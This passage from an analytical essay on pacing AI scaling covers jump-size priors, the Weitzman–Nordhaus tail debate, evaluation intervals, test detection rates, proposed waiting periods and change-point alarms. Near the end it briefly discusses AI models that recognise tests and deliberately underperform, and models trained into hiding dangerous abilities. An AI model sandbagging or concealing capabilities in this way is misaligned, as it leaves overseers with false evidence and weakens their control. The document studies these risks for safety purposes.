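If the developer knows the spread, it needs an allowance of 3.1 standard deviations above the average to reach a 1-in-1,000 risk. If it has estimated the spread from only four steps, it needs 7.2, and from twenty steps, 3.6. For a 1-in-100,000 risk, it needs 4.3 with a known spread, 23 after four steps and 5.5 after twenty. Uncertainty about the spread of ordinary growth therefore matters much more for a new policy than for one with twenty steps behind it. But this calculation treats every step as a draw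 from the same process, so it doesn't cover a jump with a new cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

The Pareto distribution, also called a power law, is the standard heavy-tailed choice. If m is the smallest possible jump, then for any x above m

P(jump > x) = (m/x)^α.

A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, doubling the size of a jump always makes it 2.8 times rarer. Under an exponential distribution with an average of 10 points, a 20-point jump is 2.7 times rarer than a 10-point jump, but an 80-point jump is 55 times rarer than a 40-point jump. If α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite average.

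The two laws also differ in how much further growth a developer should expect after discovering, partway through a step, that a jump has already reached 30 points. Under the exponential law, the expected further growth is 10 points, the same as for a jump that has just begun. Under the Pareto law with α = 1.5, it is 60 points.

A third option is a mixture, in which most steps bring only ordinary growth and a few bring a jump as well. In 1976 the economist Robert Merton used such a model for share prices, which usually move a little and occasionally jump when important news arrives. The running example is also a mixture. A mixture lets the developer estimate ordinary growth from plentiful data and reserve wide uncertainty for the jumps. Whether it has a heavy tail depends on the distribution of jump sizes.

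Whether the tail is heavy also depends on the scale. Epoch AI calls a score on its index an abstract number until someone converts it into benchmark performance. Suppose jumps on the invented index follow the exponential law, and every 10 points doubles the length of task a model can complete. The chance that a jump multiplies task length by more than y is then y^−1.44, which is a Pareto law. The same jumps are thin-tailed in index points and heavy-tailed in hours of work. The developer has to estimate the chance of crossing a given danger threshold, which is the same on both scales.

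### The running example with a Pareto law

To compare the two laws fairly, keep the 5 per cent chance of a jump and the average of 10 points, and set α at 1.5. The average of a Pareto distribution is αm/(α − 1), which here is 3m, so m is 3.33. The chance that a step brings a jump larger than x is

0.05 · (3.33/x)^1.5.

Setting this equal to the accepted risk q, as before, gives

J = 3.33 · (0.05/q)^(2/3).

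For a risk of 1 in 1,000, 0.05/q is 50, so J is 3.33 × 50^(2/3), or about 45 points. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, 0.05/q is 5,000 and J is about 975 points. The exponential law gave 39 and 85 points for the same risks. The table shows results for other exponents, all with an average jump of 10 points.

| Law for jump sizes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
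| Exponential | 16 | 39 | 62 | 85 |
| Pareto, α = 4 | 11 | 20 | 35 | 63 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 11 | 25 | 53 | 114 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 11 | 35 | 112 | 354 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 10 | 45 | 210 | 975 |

The five allowances differ by about 6 points when the target overshoot risk is 1 in 100, but at 1 in 100,000 the largest is 15 times the smallest, and whether scaling is possible at all depends on the choice of tail. With α = 1.5, even a system that scored 0 would have a 1-in-3,100 chance of overshooting on its next step, so it could never meet the 1-in-100,000 target.

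A heavy-tailed prior can be less cautious than a lighter-tailed one. At a target of 1 in 100, the heaviest tail in the table requires the smallest allowance. When two laws have the same average, the one with more very large jumps must also have more small ones, and four out of five jumps under the α = 1.5 law are smaller than 10 points. A developer who follows the original rule from 80 until it halts has about a 6 per cent chance of overshoot under this law, compared with 8 per cent under the exponential. With α = 4, the Pareto allowance exceeds the exponential one only at targets stricter than about 1 in 800,000.

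### Why the data can't settle the choice

The laws differ most on very rare jumps. A jump of more than 85 points has a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step under the exponential law and about 1 in 2,600 under the Pareto law with α = 1.5. Under the Pareto law, a developer taking one step a quarter would wait an average of about 640 years for a jump of that size.

The developer could instead estimate α from the largest observed steps. If we count same-day releases as one, Epoch AI's table of record-setting models gives 17 steps between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The earlier count of 25 steps ran to September and drew on more than one edition of the data. The six largest steps are 6.6, 6.0, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.4 points.

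A standard method, the Hill estimator, divides each of the largest few values by the largest value left out. It then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios, and the exponent α is 1 divided by that average. For the two largest steps, the ratios to the third are about 2.1 and 1.9, their logarithms average 0.69, and α is 1.4. Using the six largest steps instead gives 2.3, and using nine gives 1.1. The developer can't determine from the data where the tail begins, so it has no good reason to prefer one of these answers.

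Each estimate is also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for α runs from about 0.2 to 4.0 with two large steps, and from 0.7 to 4.4 with five. At the bottom of these ranges the average jump is infinite, and at the top the strict allowance in the running example is smaller than under the exponential law. The intervals also assume that the steps are independent, which the two largest probably weren't, and that the scores are exact. Given Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for o1-mini and o1, the step between them could have been anything from 2.9 to 10.8 points.

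Climate researchers face the same problem despite having much longer records. Pindyck knows of no data that would let anyone test one distribution for future warming against another. Nordhaus, quoted on the blog The Old Canard (2014), says more generally that data often provide little or no information about the likelihood of extreme events.

AI forecasting has mostly worked with trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method behind the Epoch index, finds a linear rise in capability, uses it to make simple forecasts and offers a way to detect rapid accelerations. These methods help estimate ordinary growth, but a developer choosing J needs a distribution for the size of the next step. Safe optimisation doesn't supply one either, since SafeOpt assumes normal distributions and LoSBO uses a fixed limit. Little published work seems to use heavy-tailed or jump models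 in either field, so a developer who wanted such a prior would have to borrow from finance and climate economics.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have debated what to do when the tail is heavy and nobody can measure it. Martin Weitzman considered how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor people might be in the future, because an extra unit is worth more to those who have little. His "dismal theorem" shows that the amount to give up now can grow without limit.

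The theorem assumes people are averse to risk at every level of consumption. Weitzman's main example is a standard formula in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^−η, where C is consumption relative to today and η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

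The next premise is that nobody knows the scale of the possible damage and it has to be learned from a finite number of observations. The Student-t argument applies again, this time to the logarithm of future consumption. Uncertainty about the scale gives the logarithm a heavy tail, even if the tail would be thin once the scale was known. Weitzman shows that this holds for a very general class of distributions, including some that rule out unlimited disasters whenever the scale is known.

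Finally, consumption must have no floor known in advance, because such a floor would limit how high the value of an extra unit could rise.

Under these premises, as disasters get larger, their probability shrinks like a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for the expected value to be finite. Pindyck explains that, taken literally, the result implies that society should be willing to sacrifice close to 100 per cent of GDP to limit warming.

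Weitzman doesn't recommend that. He argues that an analysis that omits the tail may miss the most important part, so whoever omits it should have to justify doing so.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, first disputes the premise about near-zero consumption. That premise implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies actually accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

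Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In his simplified model, consumption in disasters follows a Pareto law with exponent k, and the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1. To estimate k, he collected ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The sample of disasters gave an exponent of about 4.2, and the most extreme ones, with falls of more than 70 per cent, gave 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75. With k around 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

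This is useful evidence against the infinity, but it doesn't test Weitzman's premise directly. As Nordhaus notes, he puts the Pareto tail on consumption, while Weitzman puts it on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely. Nordhaus's records also cover disasters that countries survived, while Weitzman is concerned with events outside that experience.

Nordhaus last argues that physical evidence can limit the tail. Using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he calculates an upper limit of roughly 11°C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. This is a deliberate overestimate, because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, which strengthens the correlation between the two. He suggests truncating the distribution at around 12°C, which removes the infinity.

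Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that anyone can make the result finite by limiting the damage or truncating the tail. He objects that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit, and that nobody knows the right place. Pindyck agrees that a limit on the value of consumption makes the result finite, and adds that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a heavy one. Nordhaus (2011), in the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

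### Stopping, capping the loss or truncating the tail

The 1-in-1,000 rule for scaling never gives an infinite result, because it depends on the probability of an overshoot and ignores its size. The dismal theorem becomes relevant when larger overshoots do more damage. Suppose damage grows with the square of the overshoot, so that passing the threshold by 1 point causes 1 unit of damage and passing it by 10 points causes 100. The expected damage from a step at 80 is then about 2 units under the exponential law, but infinite under the Pareto law with α = 1.5.

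Expected damage is infinite from every other starting point too, so no safety margin can help. To minimise it, the developer would have to stop scaling entirely, even with a very weak system. Weitzman asks whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it literally, and says he doesn't know the full answer. He also asks how to compare the heavy tail of climate change with the heavy tails of its remedies. A developer has the same difficulty if stopping has its own risks, for instance because a less careful rival moves ahead. When both options have infinite expected losses, the developer can't choose between them by comparing those losses.

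Capping the loss is easier to justify, since society can't lose more than it has, but the expected damage depends on the size of the cap. If damage stops growing once a system is 50 points past the threshold, the expected damage of the step from 80 is 2.5 units under the Pareto law and 1.9 under the exponential. If it stops growing 500 points past the threshold, the figures are 19 and 2.0. A low cap can make the tail almost irrelevant, so a developer who chooses one has to explain why damage would stop growing there.

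Containment might provide such a reason. Weitzman writes that the only legitimate escape from the problem is strong advance knowledge that the total damage is limited. A developer that keeps a new model isolated until it has finished testing can argue that even a huge jump would do limited harm. As long as nobody has copied the model, it is also easier to remove than carbon dioxide, about 35 per cent of which is still in the air a century after its release. But a jump in the far tail would produce a system far more capable than the containment was designed for, and the containment would still have to hold.

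Truncating the tail means assigning zero probability to jumps above some size. If the developer cuts off the Pareto law at 100 points, the allowance J at the 1-in-1,000 level is 38; with a cutoff of 200, it is 42. At the 1-in-100,000 level, the allowances are 98 and 189, so the choice of cutoff largely determines the developer's margin.

Rarity alone doesn't justify ignoring large jumps. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls anything with a probability of up to 5 per cent "extremely unlikely", and that most risks people insure against fall within that range. To justify a cutoff on jump size, a developer would need evidence like Nordhaus's ice cores. One candidate is the full range of the Epoch index, from about 54 for a small chatbot of April 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5. It seems implausible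 that 50 per cent more compute could add more than those 108 points. But that judgement also comes from experience of ordinary steps, and the strict rule would still forbid the step from 80 with a cutoff of 108 points. If the developer could prove a cutoff, that cutoff would be a smoothness bound, so the developer could use it as L and would no longer need the prior to keep the step safe.

Weitzman advises economists to present results under many different assumptions about the extremes. For the system at 80, doing this is enough to reach a decision. After 4 points of ordinary growth it has 16 points of room left, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 every law in the table requires at least 20, so the developer should halt regardless of which tail it believes in. A system at 50 has 46 points of room, which is enough under every law at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 it is enough under the Pareto law with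 α = 4 but not under the other four, so the developer would have to defend its choice of tail.

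## Evaluating more often and waiting longer between steps

A developer that can't tell how heavy the tail of jump sizes is can take smaller steps and test after each one, which works well when capability climbs steeply through intermediate levels. It does very little against a true break, which adds the same number of points however small the step it falls in.

### What a shorter interval changes

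Write h for the evaluation interval as a fraction of the original step, L for the most that ordinary growth adds in a full step, and B for the largest true break. The most that capability can rise between two tests is then

L·h + B.

Testing more often shrinks only the first term. In the earlier example of a steep rise from 80 to 92, the first quarter-step reading was already a warning. But a true break of 30 points takes the same system to about 110 whether the developer tests once per step or four times.

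The 1-in-1,000 rule required a margin of 43 points in the running example, 4 for ordinary growth and 39 for a jump. Splitting each step in four cuts the first allowance to 1. The chance of a jump also falls, from 5 per cent per step to about 1.25 per cent per quarter-step, which might seem to justify a smaller jump allowance. But the developer now takes four quarter-steps to cover the same ground, so each can use only a quarter of the accepted risk, or 1 in 4,000. The two quarters cancel:

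J = 10 · ln(0.0125/0.00025) = 10 · ln 50 ≈ 39.

The margin therefore falls only from 43 to 40. With the Pareto law and α = 1.5, it falls from 49 to 46. A developer that kept the 1-in-1,000 target for every quarter-step would calculate a jump allowance of 25 points and run four times the risk over each full step.

Under the original rule, which has no jump allowance, more frequent testing can make an overshoot more likely. That rule halted scaling at 96, but with quarter-steps it halts at 99, so the system spends longer close to the threshold. If every jump is a true break, the total chance of overshoot when starting from 80 rises from about 8 per cent to about 9 per cent.

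The developer's gain depends on what share of jumps are true breaks. The figures in the table are calculated for a risk of 1 in 1,000 per full step, assuming that the other jumps are steep rises spread evenly over a full step. With one test per step, the margin would be 43 in every row.

| Share of jumps that are true breaks | Margin with four tests per step |
|---|---|
| All | 40 |
| Half | 33 |
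| One in ten | 18 |
| None | 11 |

If either of the last two rows applied to AI, frequent testing would be well worth the effort. But nobody knows which row applies, and a developer that has seen only a few jumps can't tell from its own record. Until it has some reason to think true breaks are rare, it should use a margin near the top of the table.

### Time spent above the threshold

Frequent testing shortens the time that an overshoot goes unnoticed. A true break can fall anywhere between two tests, so on average half the interval passes before the next one. If a step takes three months, the average delay is about 45 days with one test per step and 11 days with four. If the developer also needs two weeks to run each test and study the results, the averages rise to about 60 and 25 days, and testing more often cannot bring the delay below two weeks.

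*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why this delay matters more for some harms than for others. If the danger is misuse, the developer can test a finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, which protects the public as long as nobody steals the model. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, training it and using it inside the company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, cutting the delay from 60 days to 25 helps a lot, but a catastrophe could still happen within those 25 days.

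### Gaps between evaluations

In their MIRI paper, Barnett and Thiergart draw regular testing as a line of increasing scale, with a dot for each evaluation. A bar extends forward from each dot over the further scaling that the developer assumes is safe, and it fades with distance as confidence in the result declines. Ideally, every bar reaches past the next dot, so a recent test always covers the current system.

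In the failure Barnett and Thiergart call "too infrequent", the warning sign and the dangerous capability lie closer together than the developer expected. The developer tests, finds no warning sign and keeps scaling, and both appear before the next test. Testing more often can fix this as long as some distance remains between the two. Barnett and Thiergart also show a case where both appear at the same point, and there extra tests can't help.

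In the running example, the length of each bar shows what the developer believes L to be. A developer that thinks 8 points of room will last two steps draws a bar two steps long. If growth has risen to 7 points a step, the bar should be only one step long, and the second step isn't actually covered. More frequent dots protect against this error because the developer relies only on the start of each bar, where a wrong L matters least.

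### How likely a test is to catch the crossing

The calculations so far assume that the next evaluation will reveal any overshoot. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) does not make that assumption. Its model puts all dangers on a single scale, orders the tests by the severity of danger that each can detect, and takes the most severe danger detected as the developer's estimate. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because a test may miss an ability that the system has.

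A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at danger level y. If the system's true level is T, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, a system that has passed the danger threshold by x goes undetected with probability e^(−kx).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, where the threshold is 5 and danger rises by 1 per period. With a sensitive set of tests, the developer detects the crossing after half a period on average. With a quarter of that sensitivity, the average delay is 1.5 periods, and the chance that the developer never detects the crossing is just under 10 per cent.

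When sensitivity drops to almost nothing above level 6, as it would if the evaluators had no resources to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10 per cent for the better set of tests and 40 per cent for the weaker one. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of missing it exceeds 80 per cent with either set.

In this model, evaluating more often can catch a dangerous system earlier, but it doesn't make the developer more likely to have caught the system by the time it reaches a given danger level. That requires better tests. Bova and colleagues assume that a test which misses a danger once will miss it again until someone changes the test, so only tests for newly reached danger levels add information. Suppose a system moves from the threshold to x beyond it in four equal steps. The chance that the tests miss it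 at each step is e^(−kx/4), and multiplying the four chances gives e^(−kx), the same as for one evaluation at the end.

The formula also implies that a big overshoot is easier to notice than a small one. If k is 0.2 per index point in the running example, the tests have an 82 per cent chance of missing a system 1 point past the threshold and a 14 per cent chance of missing one 10 points past it. This holds only if the tests are hard enough to measure the larger overshoot. If the hardest test corresponds to a level 5 points above the threshold, the chance of a miss never falls below 37 per cent, however far the system has jumped.

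Bova and colleagues see a risk in testing too few models. If competition pushes companies to make a few large leaps, evaluators get little evidence of how danger grows with general capability, and an underestimate can suddenly become much worse. In one of their policy scenarios, tests have repeatedly underestimated new systems, the trend is nearing a threshold, and companies are about to release something more capable. In that case, they suggest that a government consider mandating incremental scaling to allow more time for testing and safety research.

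This is a sensible use of the model, but they don't simulate such a mandate or show how small the steps would have to be. They also write that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests raise false alarms, dangers can't all be measured on one scale, and readers can't tell from published evaluation results how sensitive the tests were.

### What sets off an evaluation

Companies' early frameworks mostly tied testing to inputs such as compute. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A 2024 revision lengthened the three-month interval to six months. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's aimed to test after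 every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

If one doubling adds 4 points, as in the running example, these compute triggers allow 4 points of ordinary growth between tests at OpenAI, 8 at Anthropic and about 10 at Google DeepMind. The calendar triggers are harder to convert into points, but at the Epoch index's recent pace of 14 points a year, six months corresponds to 7 points on average.

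A calendar trigger can also let a developer release several models with only one evaluation. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under a rule that required an evaluation only every three months, a single round could have covered all four.

In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sketched a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first would require companies to assess risk each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. Assessing risk before internal use matters because a company can use a model for months before selling it. But an assessment at the start of training has to rely on forecasts, and the second assessment comes after the whole training run. A capability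 jump during training would go unmeasured until then unless the developer also tested partly trained versions.

Resident auditors could help fill that gap. In September, Amodei had asked for outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their role as covering training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to resident auditors, but the blogger thezvi writes that neither has fully delivered, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

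More basically, a trigger based on noticing a jump takes effect only after the jump has happened. OpenAI's first framework also required tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", but a company usually recognises a breakthrough when a model trained with the new method does unexpectedly well. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about evaluations in general, which they say can mark only the latest moment at which a developer must act.

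The developer can avoid some of this delay by acting on the cause of a jump instead of the result. For example, it knows before the full run that it is about to use a new training method. A sudden drop in pretraining loss comes later, but the developer can still easily measure it during the run. A developer that notices a jump late can still lock down the weights and restrict access, but it can't count on a late trigger to prevent the overshoot.

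### What frequent testing costs

Splitting a three-month step into four requires four evaluations instead of one. If each takes two weeks and scaling stops during the tests, the developer spends 8 of every 13 weeks waiting for results. The developer could keep training while the tests run, but each result would then apply to a system two weeks out of date, and the margin would have to cover any growth in those two weeks.

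Shorter tests save time but weaken elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type. After researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator with two days may not get past 5 per cent.

In the running example, testing four times as often reduces the margin the developer needs by 3 points. But if hurried tests raise the allowance for missed capability from 5 points to 9, the developer ends up needing a margin 1 point wider than before. The developer can avoid this by authorising each whole step with a full evaluation and using quick tests during the step only to stop it early. The margin then doesn't need to allow for what the quick tests miss. The developer gives up the 3-point saving but keeps the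 protection against steep rises.

Running tests also competes with writing new ones for money and staff. Bova and colleagues find that a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. A developer's estimate falls further and further behind the truth if it spends everything on tests near the frontier, and it sees no trend leading up to the danger threshold if it tests only there. If an ambitious testing schedule leaves no time to write harder tests, the developer will eventually be using tests that are too easy for its models.

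Outside evaluators already have less time than they want. Bova and colleagues note that when METR tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, METR had far fewer resources than its own example protocol recommends. A policy that requires four times as many evaluations would need either four times as many evaluators or less thorough work from the existing ones.

Repeated testing brings another problem if the developer uses each result to fix the model. Bova and colleagues warn that developers who train away behaviour they recognise as dangerous may end up with models whose dangerous abilities are similar but harder to detect. A dangerous model can also pass by luck. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, and the developer adjusts and retests until the model passes. If the adjustments never remove the danger and each round is independent, the chance of a false pass within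 five rounds is 41 per cent. The policy should therefore limit the number of retries or require a fresh set of tests after each failure.

A model might also recognise the tests and deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning the model on correct solutions may expose this for known types of software flaw, but not for abilities beyond those of the people writing the solutions, because nobody can write the examples. If a model is hiding its abilities in this way, testing it more often will mostly repeat the same false result.

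### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

A minimum wait limits how soon the next step can begin, while adding tests does not. Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt.

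The proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei writes that no AI can yet build its own successor without human involvement, but that one may be able to in the near future. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.)

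Suppose a capability jump produces a model that would double the speed of the developer's research. If researchers start using it at once, growth rises from the usual 4 points a quarter to 8 in the next quarter. Waiting 14 days reduces that only to 7.4 points, while waiting 60 days reduces it to 5.4 and waiting 90 days to just over 4. The 90-day wait keeps the old estimate of growth roughly valid for one more quarter, which gives the developer time to measure the new rate before it takes effect.

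A doubling from one model is an invented figure, but AI assistance already has a large effect. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The wait also leaves time for slow tests. Two weeks is enough for the evaluation in the earlier example and little else. In 60 to 90 days, evaluators could try several sets of tools, fine-tune the model on demonstrations and write harder tests if the old ones had become too easy. This extra work can reduce the allowance for missed capability, which has to be larger when testing is hurried.

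The wait starts too late to prevent the jump, and a model that landed at 110 is still at 110 on the ninetieth day. The company may be using it internally for other work, since the wait covers only work that makes future models more capable, and a thief could still copy it. To protect itself against this model, a developer would have to restrict all use until the tests were finished.

The rule also needs someone to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could release a series of small improvements, each below the threshold, and never have to wait. The rule could also miss a model that has jumped in one dangerous skill but has ordinary scores on general benchmarks.

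### How much time the waits buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay from such waits. He assumes that every small improvement is subject to a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. AI that fully automates AI research would then arrive about 2 months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

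Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model for superintelligence and got a 126-day delay from a 60-day wait and a 37-day delay from a 14-day wait. The two analyses agree fairly well, but they share a model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A policy that halted all scaling for 60 days after each step would add 600 days over ten steps. Amodei's rule would slow research at each stage, but the delays would not add up in that way. He had written in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal wouldn't add that much time.

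Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates from his model that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, and unused methods accumulate, as they would under a loss limit. A developer following an incremental policy should therefore count the postponed run as a larger step than planned.

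Even so, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and the Straits Times reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That lowers the chance that someone steals the next model, whether or not its capabilities have jumped. It therefore seems too harsh to judge the postponement only by how much it delays dangerous capabilities, a measure by which it looks nearly worthless.

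### Objections to the waiting period

Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the United States could manage alone without losing its lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. His argument depends mostly on the last claim. A 90-day wait would help substantially if developers need only a few extra months to learn how to build safe systems, but it would change little if they need a decade.

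Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A company could comply fully with a waiting period and still scale past any threshold, whereas a ban sets a fixed ceiling. The ban would still need a margin below that ceiling to cope with jumps.

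The opposite complaint is that the law would give too much power to the people enforcing it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also said large companies would write the rules to shut out small ones. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than the power to block models case by case, which Amodei also proposes. But the agency could lengthen the wait, and it would probably have to decide which models the rule covers.

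Waiting also gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies observed a 60-day wait, Gould and Bostock's 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of the lead over Chinese companies. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei defends the shorter wait by saying that it at least stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen it.

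## Detecting that the growth rate has changed

Waiting between steps gives a developer time to measure growth again, but the developer still has to decide when its old figure for ordinary growth (4 points a step in the running example) no longer holds. If growth speeds up permanently and the developer keeps using 4, every later calculation will be wrong. Change-point detection methods are statistical methods that signal when the process behind a series of measurements has changed. They combine evidence from several readings, so they suit a lasting change in the growth rate much better than a single jump.

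### The CUSUM rule

The British statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, for factories that needed to notice when a production process had gone wrong. Its name, CUSUM, is short for cumulative sum. After each step, the developer asks how probable the measured gain was if growth is still at the old rate, and how probable it was if growth has risen to some specified new rate. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the evidence from that step. The developer adds it to a running total S, but never lets the total fall below zero:

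new S = max(0, old S + evidence).

When S reaches a set level, the developer raises the alarm. Without the reset at zero, a long period of ordinary growth would push S far below zero, and a real change would have to offset all of that before S could reach the alarm level.

Suppose growth may double from 4 points a step to 8. Measured gains scatter around the true rate in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently from step to step. The evidence from a measured gain x is then

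4(x − 6)/σ².

Gains above 6, the midpoint between the two rates, count as evidence of a change, and gains below 6 count against it. If σ is 2 points, a gain of x adds x − 6 to the total. With measured gains of 3, 5, 4, 8 and 9, the total stays at zero for three steps, then rises to 2 and then 5. If the alarm level is 3, the developer stops after the fifth step.

Ryan Adams and David MacKay described a Bayesian version in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). The developer keeps a probability for every possible number of steps since the last change and updates them all after each reading. In the simplest case, both rates are known and each step has a 1 per cent chance of bringing the change. The probability that growth has doubled, given the five readings above, is then 8 per cent after the fourth step and 67 per cent after the fifth. This version can also average over many possible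 new rates, so the developer doesn't have to name one in advance. But it needs a prior probability of a change, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

### How long the alarm takes

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can be both very quick and very rarely wrong. Let T be the average number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed, and I the average evidence that each reading provides after a change. When false alarms are rare, the average delay, in the worst case, is at least about

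ln(T)/I.

For bell-curve noise, I is the square of the change in growth divided by 2σ². Suppose growth doubles from 4 to 8 points and one false alarm is allowed per 100 steps, so ln(T) is 4.6. If σ is 4 points, I is 0.5 and the formula gives a delay of about 9 steps. If σ is 2 points, I is 2 and the delay is just over 2 steps.

The formula slightly overestimates the delay at this false-alarm rate. A standard approximation for CUSUM itself gives about 6 steps when the noise is 4 points, and still just over 2 steps when the noise is 2 points.

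A system that starts at 80 and gains 8 points a step crosses the threshold during its third step. With noise of 4 points, the alarm typically comes long after that. With noise of 2 points, there is about a one-in-three chance that the alarm hasn't come after two readings. Halving the noise shortens the delay far more than accepting a few extra false alarms does, though more precise measurements take more time and money, as the previous section described.

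The developer has some protection even without an alarm, because it measures the level of capability as well as the growth. If the scores are exact, it would see a system at 80 go to 88 and then 96, where the original rule would halt scaling. From 84, however, the system would go to 92, the rule would allow one more step, and the index would reach 100. The overshoot can never exceed 4 points, the difference between the two rates, because the developer takes a new reading at each step.

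So a developer worried only about a doubling could assume 8 points a step from the start and ignore detection. It would halt at 92 instead of 96, one ordinary step earlier. Detection is more useful when growth might rise so much that permanently allowing for it would stop scaling altogether. If growth might rise fivefold, to 20 points a step, a developer who always allowed for that could not take even the first step from 80. With an alarm, the developer could keep assuming 4 points until the evidence changed, but the first fast step would take the system from 80 to 100. The safety margin has to cover that step because there are no readings at the new rate yet.

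### How many false alarms to accept

With noise of 4 points, accepting one false alarm every 10 steps instead of every 100 cuts the detection delay from about 6 steps to about 2.5, which means nearly 30 points less growth at the new rate before anyone notices. If each alarm stops scaling for the length of one step while staff investigate, false alarms would slow the developer by roughly a tenth. That slowdown seems worth accepting for a developer near a danger threshold.

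It is hard to get people to keep responding to alarms. If growth changes once in 50 steps, five out of six alarms will be false, and a company under pressure from rivals will get used to explaining them away. A policy can reduce this temptation by making the first response automatic and easy to absorb. For instance, any alarm could raise the growth allowance from 4 points to 8 until later readings justify lowering it again. In the running example, the developer loses at most one step this way, so it can tolerate a sensitive alarm.

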